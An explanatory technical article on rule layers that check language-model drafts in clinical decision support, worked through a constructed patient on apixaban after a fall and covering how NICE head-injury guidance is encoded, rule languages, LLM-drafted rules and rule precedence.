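# Executable rule layers over language-model outputs in clinical decision support

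## The parts of a rule layer

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. Its most familiar form is a warning that two drugs interact, but it also includes dose calculators, reminders that a test is due and programs that suggest a treatment. Most of this software works on data already entered in coded form, such as a drug list or a laboratory value. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also read free text and answer in prose, which makes them attractive for decision support. But they can produce a fluent answer that contradicts a guideline. A rule layer is ordinary code meant to reduce that risk by applying explicit clinical rules to a model's input or output to determine what may happen next.

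Hand-written rules are much older than language models. Arden Syntax, whose rationale Hripcsak and colleagues published in 1994, packages clinical logic into units called Medical Logic Modules. PROforma is a language for modelling whole guidelines, and GLIF compiles them into hierarchies of tasks. In *EndoGov*, a 2026 preprint on endometrial cancer, Dai, Shi and colleagues credit this tradition with reliable execution but note the drawback that people must structure the inputs by hand. For example, a rule about anticoagulants and falls can run on two coded fields but not on a sentence in a nurse's note. A language model can fill in those fields, but every later step then depends on whether it does so correctly.

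### One request, step by step

The example in this section is a constructed patient, aged 78, who takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting). The patient fell two days ago and now has a new headache. After a fall, a headache can be the first sign of bleeding inside the skull, and an anticoagulant makes such bleeding more dangerous. The record lists apixaban in coded form, and the patient mentions the headache in a message asking the clinic what to take for it. The fall appears only in a nurse's free-text note. A language-model assistant drafts a reply telling the patient to take paracetamol and call again if the headache lasts a week. Clinic staff can send the reply with one click.

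Before the draft reaches the staff, an extractor turns the record, the message and the draft into facts. A fact is a typed value that a rule can read, meaning that it can take only certain forms, such as yes, no or a number. The extractor is often a language model itself. A validator, which is plain code, then evaluates the rules on the facts:

```
facts     age: 78
          takes an anticoagulant: yes
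          fell in the past 7 days: yes
          new headache: yes
          assessed for bleeding since the headache began: no
          draft recommends urgent assessment: no

rule      IF      takes an anticoagulant
                  AND fell in the past 7 days
                  AND new headache
          UNLESS  assessed for bleeding since the headache began
          THEN    the reply must recommend urgent assessment

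verdict   escalate
```

The conditions after "IF" form the rule's trigger. The "UNLESS" line is an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from applying even when the trigger holds. The validator returns one of four verdicts: pass lets the draft through, revise changes it or sends it back for rewriting, block withholds it, and escalate sends it to a clinician. The action in this example is a handoff, in which the system withholds the paracetamol reply and sends it to the clinician on duty for review, along with the rule that fired. The system also stores a decision trace, a record of the facts, rules, versions and verdict that lets somebody else recompute the result.

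Now suppose the extractor overlooks the nurse's note. The validator receives "fell in the past 7 days: no", so the rule does not fire, and the paracetamol reply passes and is sent. The rule was correct and the code ran as written. The fall is a missed trigger, meaning that it is true of the patient but missing from the facts the validator receives. The validator cannot correct the omission because it can act only on those facts. This limit has no settled name, but "validator boundary problem" describes it well enough.

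Language models already read patient records at scale. Duke University's health system runs a tool called Scout, which answers questions about a single patient's record and links each claim to its source. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, count 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over eleven months. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so it corresponds only to the reading step of a rule layer. In an earlier randomised trial summarised in the paper, Scout cut the time for chart tasks by 37.6%, met the trial's criteria for being no worse on accuracy, and did better on completeness. A manual review of 187 of its claims found nothing fabricated. These results are encouraging for a tool whose users ask their own questions and can check the citations. An extractor in a rule layer runs the same fixed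 questions against every record, usually with nobody checking the answers, and citations cannot reveal a note that the model skipped.

### Where the rules can sit

Rules can run before the model writes. In *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe VerClin, which compiles guideline conditions into executable form and matches them to the patient's case. Language models acting as specialty reviewers screen the matches, and the remaining guidance is added to the context of another model, which writes the answer. That model is instructed to include the guidance, but Fan and colleagues state that no output checker or retry loop enforces the instruction. For the constructed patient, a system of this design could supply the advice on falls and anticoagulants and still produce the paracetamol reply.

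On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, VerClin scored 50.4, against 45.7 for a baseline that only retrieved guideline text. The two tied at 90.5 on part of LLMEval-Med. Fan and colleagues describe these results as fitted performance because they refined the system on failures from the target benchmarks.

Rules can also check what the model has written. In the preprint *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built such a layer for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decided on its four checks, one of which requires a reply to a person in crisis to include a recognised crisis resource. A language model answers sixteen factual questions about the conversation and the reply. For one question, code replaces the model's answer with the result of a text search for the US emergency numbers 988 and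 911. Code then applies the checks and lets the reply through, appends a line referring the person to a professional, or substitutes a fallback message.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) extends output checking from text to actions, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility. A separate layer compares each proposed action with versioned policies and a frozen snapshot of the patient's data, and returns approve, revise, veto or escalate. The snapshot preserves the data the system had when the action was proposed, which helps an investigator later, but it doesn't help with a fall that was never recorded in it. Wu and colleagues have run ClinGuard only on historical records. The patient-portal demonstration in *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) is closer to the constructed case. An assistant drafts replies to patients under four norms, one of which requires clinician review of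 medication advice, and a runtime policy allows, blocks or escalates each draft. The demonstration tests the mechanism, and the paper does not claim that the resulting judgments are medically adequate.

The most thorough arrangement takes the decision away from the model entirely. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) presents MedDEx, a system in which a language model reads the record and fills in the conditions named in a guideline. Code computes whatever follows from those conditions, such as a cancer's stage, and follows the guideline's decision graph to the permitted treatments. The model then writes a plan within those limits.

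Dai and colleagues put the difference in symbols. A plain model maps the evidence x straight to a decision, D(x) = f(x). A rule wrapper corrects that decision afterwards, D(x) = R(f(x)). Their own system computes D(x) = G(P(x), R), where P extracts structured evidence, R now stands for the rule set, and G decides under those rules. They object that the wrapper acts too late to guide evidence gathering. This objection has some force for the constructed patient, since a rule that already had "anticoagulant" and "new headache" could trigger a search of the notes for a fall.

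A wrapper is still practical because it can go around a model that a hospital buys and cannot alter. Wu and colleagues deliberately keep their layer fixed while the model underneath changes. However, rules can decide only what a guideline settles. When no mandatory rule fires, the system of Dai and colleagues falls back on a language model working from retrieved guideline text. MedDEx beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point on one of Lu and colleagues' benchmarks, where several options can remain open after the rules have run.

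Some evidence from ophthalmology supports using models to extract information and code to make decisions. Wang, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, reviewed 37 studies of general-purpose models and found them fairly reliable at extracting measurements from standardised reports, but much less so at planning treatment. In one study they cite, by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT chose an appropriate type of replacement lens in 37.8% of cases, compared with 72.1% for surgeons. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping calculations separate from generated text and checking recommendations against predefined clinical rules. However, nurses' notes are much harder to read than printed eye reports, so the good extraction results may not carry over to them.

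### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

A simpler option than any of these is to put the rules in the prompt and instruct the model to follow them. Lu and colleagues compared this with running the rules as code on lung-cancer cases. The model and the code received the same patient state and disease stage, and had only to pick the treatment scenario that applied.

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact agreement with the reference |
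|---|---|
| Model, with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model, with the guideline's entry rules word for word | 59.5% |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, plus nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Code | 79.9% |

The gap was widest for metastatic cancer, where the best prompt reached 52.1% and the code 86.8%. On a coarser measure, which counted only whether the group of scenarios was right, the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the code at 94.2%. So the prompted model mostly found the right group but confused similar scenarios within it. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues tested only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a frontier model might close much of the gap. Their reference answers also come from clinicians' written plans, without independent adjudication.

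Lyu and colleagues ran a comparison of the same kind with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One copy served as a judge that received the rule text in its prompt; the other served as the extractor for the coded rules. Of 65 replies that already contained a crisis number, the judge demanded that 55 add one. Asked as an extractor whether those 55 replies contained a crisis resource, the same model answered yes for 54. It had the fact and misapplied the rule. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, which did not receive the result of the text search.)

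The judge, however, raised fewer false alarms on the crisis-resource check. Of the 81 conversations that did not violate the check according to the clinicians' labels, the judge wrongly flagged 23 and the rule layer 39. Code also did not make the system as a whole more consistent. When Lyu and colleagues turned on random sampling, 37 of 294 outcomes changed between runs for the rule layer, compared with 30 for the judge. The rule layer's outcomes changed because the extractor's answers varied, even though the rules did not. The code guarantees only that the same facts always give the same verdict and that anyone who disputes a verdict can see which fact or rule produced it. Lyu and colleagues write that the extractor's faithfulness limits this guarantee.

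Lu and colleagues tested how input quality affects the output of their rule code by keeping the code fixed and degrading its inputs in stages. With structured values, the code's scenario matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 24.7% when the inputs were a free-text profile and a disease stage predicted by the model.

### Three things called override

Papers on rule layers use the word "override" for three different events, and it is worth keeping them apart.

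In a rule override, two rules fire and one defeats the other. Dai and colleagues' standard example is a tumour with a POLE mutation. Guidelines assign it to the low-risk group even when the tissue looks high-grade under the microscope, so the molecular rule overrides the rule about appearance. For the constructed patient, the rule about anticoagulants and falls would have to override a general rule that allows self-care advice for headaches.

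A rule layer can also overrule the model, as when it withholds the paracetamol draft. Calling this a verdict (revise, block or escalate) avoids confusion.

A clinician override is a clinician's decision to proceed against a verdict or alert. For example, the clinician on duty might phone the patient, learn that the "fall" was a stumble onto a sofa, and send the draft after all. Overrides can reveal problems with the rules. In Wu and colleagues' design, when the override rate for a task passes a set ceiling, staff adjust the threshold in a shadow mode that does not affect care, and clinicians review the new setting before it goes live. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes letting repeated overrides trigger the restriction or suspension of a tool. However, a high override rate may mean that the rule is bad, that the extractor is supplying false facts,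 or that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts.

### How much authority the rules have

Researchers often call the combination of a language model with explicit knowledge "neuro-symbolic". *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review released as a preprint, found 21 peer-reviewed studies of such systems in medicine, all from 2025 or 2026. It sorts the systems into four patterns by how far the knowledge part can block the model's output.

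| Pattern | What the knowledge part can do | Median gain over baseline (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes facts that the model produces, without constraining the model | 9% (7.7–9.9%) |
| Rule-guided generation | Shapes the prompt or the permitted answers, but cannot reject an answer | 16% (3.1–82.0%) |
| Knowledge retrieval | Supplies evidence from a structured source; the model has the last word | 26% (3.7–125.6%) |
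| Iterative validation | Checks the answer and can force a rewrite or an abstention | 40% (5.3–60.5%) |

The ordering fits VerClin, which cannot reject an answer, and the checking loop at the top of the scale closely resembles Lyu and colleagues' layer. The ordering fits MedDEx badly. Read literally, the review's definitions classify a system in which the model extracts facts and a symbolic component processes them as structured output, the pattern with the least authority, yet in MedDEx the rules make every guideline decision. The mismatch arises because the scale measures the power to reject what a model has written, and there is little to reject when the model never makes the decisions.

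Gorenshtein and colleagues read the rising medians as a sign that a veto improves performance. Their clearest case is a sleep-medicine system by Tan and colleagues, which checks diagnoses with a logic program and reached 99.5% accuracy, against 82.6% for GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompting. But only 14 of the 21 studies gave a numerical comparison, so each median comes from only a handful of studies, and the ranges overlap heavily. Vetoes are also slow and expensive. Systems in this group took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, and one study reported a hundredfold rise in cost.

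In its text, the review rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mainly for weaknesses in analysis, which it reports in 19. In its study-by-study table, it rates only 6 at high risk overall and only 3 for analysis. The text and table probably apply different standards. In the text, a missing calibration check (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies) counts against a study, but according to the methods section, this alone should not. Even if the table's lower ratings are right, the studies covered different tasks and used different baselines, so the medians cannot show that the veto caused the larger gains.

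## Writing clinical guidance as rules with triggers

Most clinical guidance comes as prose, so somebody must turn it into rules before a validator can run it. A team chooses a statement, splits it into trigger, exclusions, action and urgency, and defines each fact it mentions. The team also keeps the source passage with the rule and has clinicians settle anything the wording leaves open. These steps can be shown with the constructed patient (aged 78, on apixaban, with a fall two days ago and a new headache) and the head-injury guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that issues clinical guidelines in England.

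### One recommendation, worked through

NICE guideline NG232 mentions anticoagulants in several places. Its *Algorithm for selecting people 16 and over for a CT head scan* (2023) is a flowchart for deciding who needs a CT scan, which can show bleeding inside the skull. For people who take an anticoagulant but have none of the more serious signs, the instruction is to "consider" a scan within 8 hours of the injury, or within 1 hour if they arrive later than that. Only hospital staff can follow this instruction. The clinic's draft reply goes to a patient at home, so it needs to address whether the patient should go to hospital. Recommendation 1.2.4 covers that decision by listing risk factors for referring someone with a head injury to an emergency department, including current anticoagulant treatment, vomiting, seizures and previous brain surgery. So a rule layer that checks replies to patients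 should encode 1.2.4, and one that checks scan orders should encode the flowchart.

Recommendation 1.2.4 has a trigger with two conditions, a head injury and current anticoagulant treatment, and the action is referral. The rule in the previous section also required a new headache, which made it too narrow. Any one factor on NICE's list is enough for referral, so someone on apixaban who hits their head should be referred even if they feel fine.

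NICE excludes people whose only antiplatelet, a type of drug that also reduces clotting, is aspirin. That exclusion belongs in a companion rule. "Assessed for bleeding" is a practical addition, without which the rule would send the same patient back to hospital after every message. The referral list sets no deadline in hours, but "today" is a fair reading because, under the flowchart, a patient injured two days ago is well past the 8 hours and would be due any scan within an hour of arriving.

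Each fact then needs a type, a time window and, if it is a quantity, a unit. "Takes an anticoagulant" is a yes-or-no value, and NICE lists the drugs that count: vitamin K antagonists, direct-acting oral anticoagulants (such as apixaban), heparin and low-molecular-weight heparins. "Current" could mean an active prescription on the day of the message. A window also needs a starting point, which guideline writers sometimes leave unclear. In August 2023, NICE amended a recommendation to make clear that a four-hour observation period runs from the time of the injury (*Update information*).

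Experts can get units wrong when they write rules. Scott, Heigl and colleagues, in *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge*, describe a volunteer project in 2022 and 2023 that tried to put NICE's guideline on type 2 diabetes into computable form. One row of their sample decision table applies when the latest HbA1c is above 11.0 mmol/L. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Laboratories report it in mmol/mol or as a percentage, whereas mmol/L is the unit for blood glucose. The paper uses the right unit elsewhere, so this is probably a slip. Code that ignored the unit would compare 11 with a typical HbA1c of 40 or 50 mmol/mol, and the rule would fire for almost everyone.

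Keeping the source passage beside the rule lets a reviewer compare the two. Scott and colleagues call this traceability, meaning that a developer can show how each element of the guideline appears in the product and where each element of the product came from. For example, one published copy of NG232's referral list gives "current anticoagulant and antiplatelet (except aspirin monotherapy) treatment" as a single risk factor. A programmer who encoded that literally would require both kinds of drug, and the rule would never fire for a patient who takes only apixaban. NICE clarified in July 2023 that either kind counts. Without the source passage and the date of its wording, the rule would just look strict, but with them a reviewer can find the mistake quickly.

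Careful reading of the guideline cannot settle every question. The guideline is about head injuries, but the nurse's note records a fall, so the rule's writer must decide whether a fall counts when nobody recorded whether the patient's head hit anything. The writer must also decide how many days a fall should count for. Neither the referral list nor the anticoagulant step of the flowchart has a cut-off for old injuries, and bleeding can become apparent weeks after a minor knock. The seven days in the constructed rule are therefore a clinical choice. A longer window would catch more slow bleeds but also refer more people who are fine.

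"Consider" would be the difficult word in a rule about scans. GPnotebook, a reference site for family doctors, has what appears to be the older wording, an instruction to "perform" the scan within 8 hours. In March 2019 a coroner wrote to NICE with concerns about the care of people on anticoagulants who have mild head injuries, and NICE's *2019 surveillance of head injury* (2019) announced a partial update. The 2023 flowchart uses "consider" for people on anticoagulants, but "do" for people with, for example, more than 30 minutes of amnesia for events before the injury. SPS's *Head injury*, a short NHS commentary, adds that NICE also withdrew its quality statement on scans for people taking anticoagulants.

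Hospitals can still be firmer than NICE. Oxford University Hospitals' *Management of oral anticoagulation in adult patients with head injury* (2026) states that, with an exception, all such patients should have a CT scan within 8 hours of admission. "Should" is stronger than NICE's "consider", and NICE does not count the time from admission. A rule that encodes "consider" as an order goes further than NICE does, but a rule set that omits it loses the advice. Of the four verdicts, escalate fits "consider" best because a clinician then considers whether to scan.

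With those decisions made, the referral rule for the constructed patient might look like this:

```
source    NICE NG232, recommendation 1.2.4, as clarified July 2023

IF        takes an anticoagulant       (yes/no; active prescription today)
          AND fell in the past 7 days  (yes/no; counted from the message)
UNLESS    the record states that the head was not hit
          OR assessed for bleeding since the fall,
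             with no new headache after that assessment
THEN      the reply must send the patient to an emergency department
URGENCY   today

settled by clinicians: a fall counts as a head injury unless the
          record rules it out; the 7-day window; "today"
```

The last entry shows which parts of the rule come from NICE and which the clinic decided. New staff will need this entry most, but it is easy to leave out.

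### Four levels, from prose to running code

HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, divides the path from guideline to software into four levels. Its *Clinical Practice Guidelines* treats them as a continuum, and in practice they overlap.

| Level | What it contains | For the constructed patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | Recommendations in prose, with the evidence behind them | Recommendation 1.2.4 |
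| 2. Semi-structured | Flow diagrams, decision tables, definitions of terms | The rule as set out above |
| 3. Structured | Computable logic with standard medical codes, which different health systems can share | The same rule, with a coded list of anticoagulants |
| 4. Executable | Software running in one clinical system | The rule in the clinic's validator, matched to the clinic's own drug codes |

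Most of the clinical judgement goes into the step from level 1 to level 2. Scott and colleagues learned this when they tried to skip the step. At their first meeting, in November 2022, a technical team tried to write NICE's diabetes recommendations directly in level 3 languages and produced only fragments. The project then switched to a plain logical model, using a World Health Organization template that includes user scenarios, a data dictionary and decision logic. The team also narrowed the task to one event, the first prescription of a diabetes drug.

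A diagram may also omit conditions that a program needs. NICE had already published a visual summary of the diabetes drugs, but Scott and colleagues concluded that it showed how clinicians think through the problem without fully specifying a process. A programmer implementing it would have had to invent the missing conditions.

Level 4 carries a different risk because each site must match the shared codes to its own. If a clinic's system stores apixaban under a local code that nobody added to the list, a correct level 3 rule will treat the constructed patient as taking no anticoagulant.

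### Four forms a rule can take

An event-condition-action rule specifies when to check, what to check for and what to do. HL7 puts recommendations in this form at level 3. The rule above has this form, and its event is the arrival of a draft reply. If it instead ran whenever a fall was recorded, the clinic might hear about the constructed patient two days earlier, before there was any message to answer. This form handles timing well and suits alerts, but is much worse at showing a reader how forty such rules behave together.

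A decision table helps with that. Each row gives a combination of inputs and the action that follows, so a clinician who has never programmed can read the table and notice a missing combination. But every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, and Scott and colleagues expect this to be a problem for complex guidelines and for patients with several diseases. A table can also look finished when it isn't. Two rows of their sample table end in "prescribe metformin unless contraindicated", with a note that somebody can add a rule defining contraindication. Until that rule is added, the table doesn't specify which patients to exclude.

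Clinical Quality Language, or CQL, is HL7's language for stating clinical logic over patient records. Its strengths are dates, quantities with units, and lists of codes. In simplified form, the two conditions of the trigger would be:

```
define "Takes an anticoagulant":
  exists ([MedicationRequest: "Anticoagulants"] M
    where M.status = 'active')

define "Fell in the past 7 days":
  exists ([Observation: "Fall"] F
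    where F.effective 7 days or less before Now())
```

This language has time windows built in, so nobody has to write date arithmetic. As with the older rule languages, though, an extractor must first convert the fall described in the nurse's note into a code.

Answer set programming comes from logic research. A program is a list of rules in which the conclusion comes first and the sign ":-" means "if". In this form, one rule can cover anticoagulants and antiplatelets together:

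```
refer("emergency department") :-
    fell_within_7_days,
    1 { takes("anticoagulant");
        takes("antiplatelet, other than aspirin alone") },
    not head_not_hit,
    not cleared_since_fall.
```

The "1" before the braces means "at least one of these", which settles the confusion over "and" in NICE's list. Exclusions and counting conditions such as "two of the following three" are just as short. A general-purpose solver works out everything that follows from the rules and the patient's facts. However, "not" holds whenever a fact is absent from the program, so this rule fires if nobody recorded whether the head was hit, which is the cautious result. The rule does not fire if the fall itself went unrecorded.

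For a handful of rules, the format matters less than the definitions the rules use. A team could reasonably agree on a decision table with its clinicians, then write the logic in whatever language its validator runs.

### Rules drafted by language models

Writing rules by hand takes many exchanges between clinicians and programmers, so several groups have tried using language models to write the first draft. The results depend heavily on what source material the model is given.

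In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write rules for triaging people with Covid-19. The prompts they published contain no guideline text. They compared the models' rules with a set of 41 rules that senior clinicians had written for a monitoring system used in two hospitals. To do this, they ran each drafted rule set on data from 109 patients and counted how often it gave the same result as the clinicians' rules across 3,277 triage decisions.

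When the prompt did not list the variables to use, many drafts were about something else, such as mask wearing, curfew violations or intensive-care occupancy. Adding an example from finance to the prompt helped somewhat, but only 6 of 20 drafts used variables comparable with the clinicians', and those 6 agreed with the clinicians' rules in 1.7% to 26.4% of decisions. With the variables listed, mean agreement ranged from 31.62% to 81.70%, depending on the model and the style of prompt. The best result came from Grok-4, which wrote a clinical protocol, then rules, then code.

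Agreement varied from 15.17% to 86.42% across ten repeated runs of one prompting method on GPT-3.5. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The score treats all disagreements alike, so it does not show how many high-risk patients a draft would have classified as low-risk. Still, the jump in agreement after the variables were added to the prompt is a good reason to define the facts before asking a model for rules.

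In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 NICE guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer, which it converted to answer set programs in three stages. The model listed the medical terms, then the relations between them (such as "offer" and "have"), and then wrote rules from both. The prompt for each stage included six worked examples. Without examples, the model failed to produce valid programs.

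Three clinicians compared every rule with its source sentence. On the lung-cancer guideline, accuracy averaged 54.8%, against 58.2% when the model wrote the rules in a single step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pancreatic rules scored better, but all six worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, so lung cancer is the fairer test. Most errors were omissions from otherwise plausible rules. The model rarely invented content; the only case in the pancreatic rules was "pancreatic protocol CT" where NICE had written "CT". One typical omission was the word "urgent", which is more serious than an error count suggests because someone who may be bleeding inside the skull could be given an appointment the following week.

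Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 short patient descriptions prepared by oncologists. The model extracted the facts and a solver applied the rules. Of the system's recommendations, 89.4% were correct (precision). It missed 18 of the 77 recommendations it should have made, for a recall of 76.6%. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 82.5%. In the patient-by-patient results, 7 of the 18 misses were the same recommendation.

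Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to patient facts that the model missed or added, so the 82.5% score largely measures how well the model extracted facts from descriptions a few sentences long, rather than the quality of the drafted rules. The 20 patients also triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were untested.

Guidelines can also be turned into decision trees. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft trees from guidelines on headache, low back pain and prostate cancer. People checked each tree and, if they found faults, changed the prompt and regenerated the tree. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required, and it handled time limits, such as symptoms lasting more than a set number of weeks, less reliably than symptoms. GPT-4o runs a finished tree by answering its yes-or-no questions about a patient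 one at a time.

In this preprint, the system caught every patient who needed a referral, and its F1 scores for the referral decision were between 0.85 and 1.00. Those scores overstate its performance, because only 35 of the 323 test cases described someone who should not be referred, and none of those had back pain. A program that referred everybody would score 0.87 for headache, 1.00 for back pain and 0.97 for prostate cancer. The system did worse at choosing the correct pathway, with F1 scores of 0.47, 0.72 and 0.77 respectively. A language model also wrote the test cases from the trees, so if a tree had left out anticoagulants, no test case would have been about them and the omission would not have lowered the scores.

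Many recommendations drop out when guidelines are converted to rules in bulk. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a preprint, a language model found 4,750 candidate recommendations in 841 guideline documents. The project kept 3,796 of these and turned each into a decision tree, but only 2,800 trees passed a check for completeness, clear conditions, full branches and support in the text. Of those, 2,793 became working Python functions. A language model checked the trees, which may be good enough for the project's purpose of generating training questions for medical models. But clinicians need to review the rules in a layer that decides which messages reach patients.

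*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models find rules in a document more reliably than they fill in the details of each rule. The paper describes a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests and tests it on texts such as the EU AI Act and the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American health-data law. The pipeline records each rule's scope, conditions, exceptions, requirement and supporting evidence, with a pointer to the source. The models were fairly good at finding the passages that contain a rule, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.84 against human annotators. But the fields they filled in had an average similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30 to the annotators' versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap may be a matter of phrasing, but errors in the conditions and exceptions would matter because those fields decide whether a rule fires.

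Datla and colleagues report extracting 522 rules, or 427 after removing duplicates, of which 58.8% were testable, meaning they could be checked with a clear pass or fail. (The counts for the four documents they list add up to only 475 and 385, so the totals may include another document.) The testable share was 85.7% for HIPAA and 33.3% for the AI Act. They found that single sentences made poor input, because a rule often depends on a qualifier in the sentence before or after. Paragraphs worked best, which is a reason to store the whole paragraph as the source passage.

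In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used a system to extract 3,896 rules from 115 documents of companies' instructions for people who label data. They reported supporting evidence in the source for 84.8% of the rules, coverage of 82.6%, and a hallucination rate of 3.2%, compared with 15.7% for a version without the checking stages. These rates come mostly from a program that scores how similar a rule's wording is to sentences in the source. Such scores can miss the errors that matter most in medicine, because "give if the patient takes warfarin" and "do not give if the patient takes warfarin" have nearly the same wording.

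SAGE's search for gaps is the more useful idea for a clinical team. It found something missing, ambiguous or underspecified in 26.7% of the rules and generated a question about each gap for a human reviewer. For NG232, a good question would be whether a fall counts as a head injury.

### Guidance that resists encoding

Recommendations that specify an order of events are a recurring problem. One NICE recommendation is to offer a particular CT scan before draining a blocked bile duct, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. A rule for this needs two facts, a planned drainage and a completed scan, and it has to run before the drainage begins. Answer set programming and CQL can both express such a rule, but it is hard to notice that the recommendation contains two events because it is worded as a single instruction.

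Vague terms are harder, because the missing information is not in the text. Scott and colleagues sorted the terms in the diabetes guideline into three groups. Some, such as "stable" and "unstable" diabetes, correspond to known test values, so code can evaluate them. Others also need a clinician's input. They left the third group entirely to clinicians. For example, the guideline advises investigating "unexplained discrepancies" between HbA1c and other glucose measurements, but no numeric threshold defines when a discrepancy is unexplained.

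NICE's referral list also includes an item of this kind, the professional's continuing concern about the diagnosis. A programmer can easily encode this as a yes-or-no fact, but only a clinician can supply the value. An extractor would have to guess it from the tone of a note, and in the constructed case no clinician has yet considered the headache. It is more honest to leave the item out of the automatic trigger and give staff a button that sends any draft to a clinician.

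Other statements are not about patients. The lung-cancer guideline says that every cancer alliance, a regional NHS partnership, should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scans. That sentence mentions no patient, so it has no trigger. Gupta and colleagues' method produced no rule for statements like this. They count that as a missing translation, but it is the right outcome for a rule layer. The statement belongs in an audit of the service. Listing the omitted statements, with reasons, still helps keep people from later mistaking the rule set for the whole guideline.

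Guideline writers could prevent some of these difficulties during drafting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could run automatic translation while drafting a guideline and treat failed rules as a sign of unclear wording. Scott and colleagues want clinicians and programmers to write the prose and the logic together. Either practice might have caught the "and" between anticoagulant and antiplatelet before publication.

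## Deciding which rule prevails

People usually write clinical rules from one guideline at a time, but one patient can meet the conditions of several guidelines. Precedence matters when rules that fire together call for different actions. Some rules overlap deliberately and lead to the same warning, so it hardly matters which runs first. At Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York, for example, three Arden Syntax modules checked for the danger of low potassium in a patient taking the heart drug digoxin. A digoxin order activated one module, a potassium result another, and a digoxin level the third.

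The constructed patient (on apixaban, with a fall two days ago and a new headache) sets off three rules:

```
pain          IF       reports pain
              THEN     offer simple pain relief at home
              VERDICT  pass

ibuprofen     IF       reports pain
                       AND takes an anticoagulant
              THEN     warn against ibuprofen and other
                       anti-inflammatory drugs
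              VERDICT  revise

head injury   IF       takes an anticoagulant
                       AND fell in the past 7 days
              UNLESS   cleared
              THEN     send to an emergency department today
              VERDICT  escalate
```

"Cleared" means that one of the two exclusions in the referral rule above applies. Either the patient did not hit their head, or someone has assessed them since the fall and no new headache has followed. The warning is included because anti-inflammatory drugs can cause bleeding.

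The pain rule and the head-injury rule conflict, because the patient cannot both stay at home and go to hospital. The ibuprofen rule conflicts with neither. A good encoding should therefore let the head-injury rule defeat the pain rule while keeping the ibuprofen warning. The patient then goes to the emergency department today and takes no ibuprofen in the meantime.

### Four encodings of precedence

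Decision Model and Notation, or DMN, is a standard for writing decisions as tables. Its publisher is the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. Each DMN table has a hit policy, which determines the result when more than one row matches. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation, v1.5* defines seven of them. (Version 1.6 came out in September 2026, according to OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026).)

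| Hit policy | Result when several rows match | Result for the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | None; overlapping rows make the table invalid | Invalid table |
| Any | Any matching row, provided they all agree | Undefined, because they disagree |
| Priority | The row whose output ranks highest in a stated list | Head injury |
| First | The matching row nearest the top | Depends on the order of the rows |
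| Output order | All matching rows, ranked by output | Head injury, ibuprofen, pain |
| Rule order | All matching rows, from the top down | All three, as listed |
| Collect | All matching rows in no set order, or their sum, minimum, maximum or count | All three |

The simplest way to encode precedence is an ordered list, as in the First policy. The validator checks the rules from the top and stops at the first one that fires. With the three rules in the order above, it stops at the pain rule and returns "pass", and the clinic sends the paracetamol reply. With the head-injury rule at the top, it returns "escalate" but never reaches the ibuprofen rule, so it omits the warning. OMG includes this policy because it is common, but does not consider it good practice. The meaning of the table depends on the order of its rows, which makes it hard to check by hand.

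Numeric priority gives each rule a number instead of a place in a list. If the head-injury rule has 90, the ibuprofen rule 50 and the pain rule 20, a validator that keeps only the highest-numbered rule makes the correct referral but again omits the warning. The numbers rank every rule against every other, including rules that do not conflict.

HL7's *Arden Syntax 3.0* (2023) gives each module an optional priority from 1 to 99, with a default of 50. This priority sets only the order in which modules run when several are due at once. A separate urgency number, also from 1 to 99, records how important a module's action is if it goes ahead. Neither number lets one module override another.

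A later rule can override an earlier one, even if the earlier rule has higher priority. Chen's *Guideline Definition Language v2 (GDL2)* specifies a clinical rule language in which higher-priority rules run earlier and rules act by setting values. Suppose the head-injury rule runs early and sets the advice to "emergency department", and the pain rule runs later and sets the same field to "pain relief at home". In an engine that simply runs the rules in order, the later value would replace the earlier one, so the lower-priority rule would prevail.

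Priority numbers are also hard to transfer between institutions. HL7 makes each institution responsible for keeping its priorities free of conflicts and expects an institution that borrows modules to adjust the numbers. One of HL7's examples is a priority of 40.5, which suggests that new rules sometimes have to be fitted between existing ones as a rule set grows.

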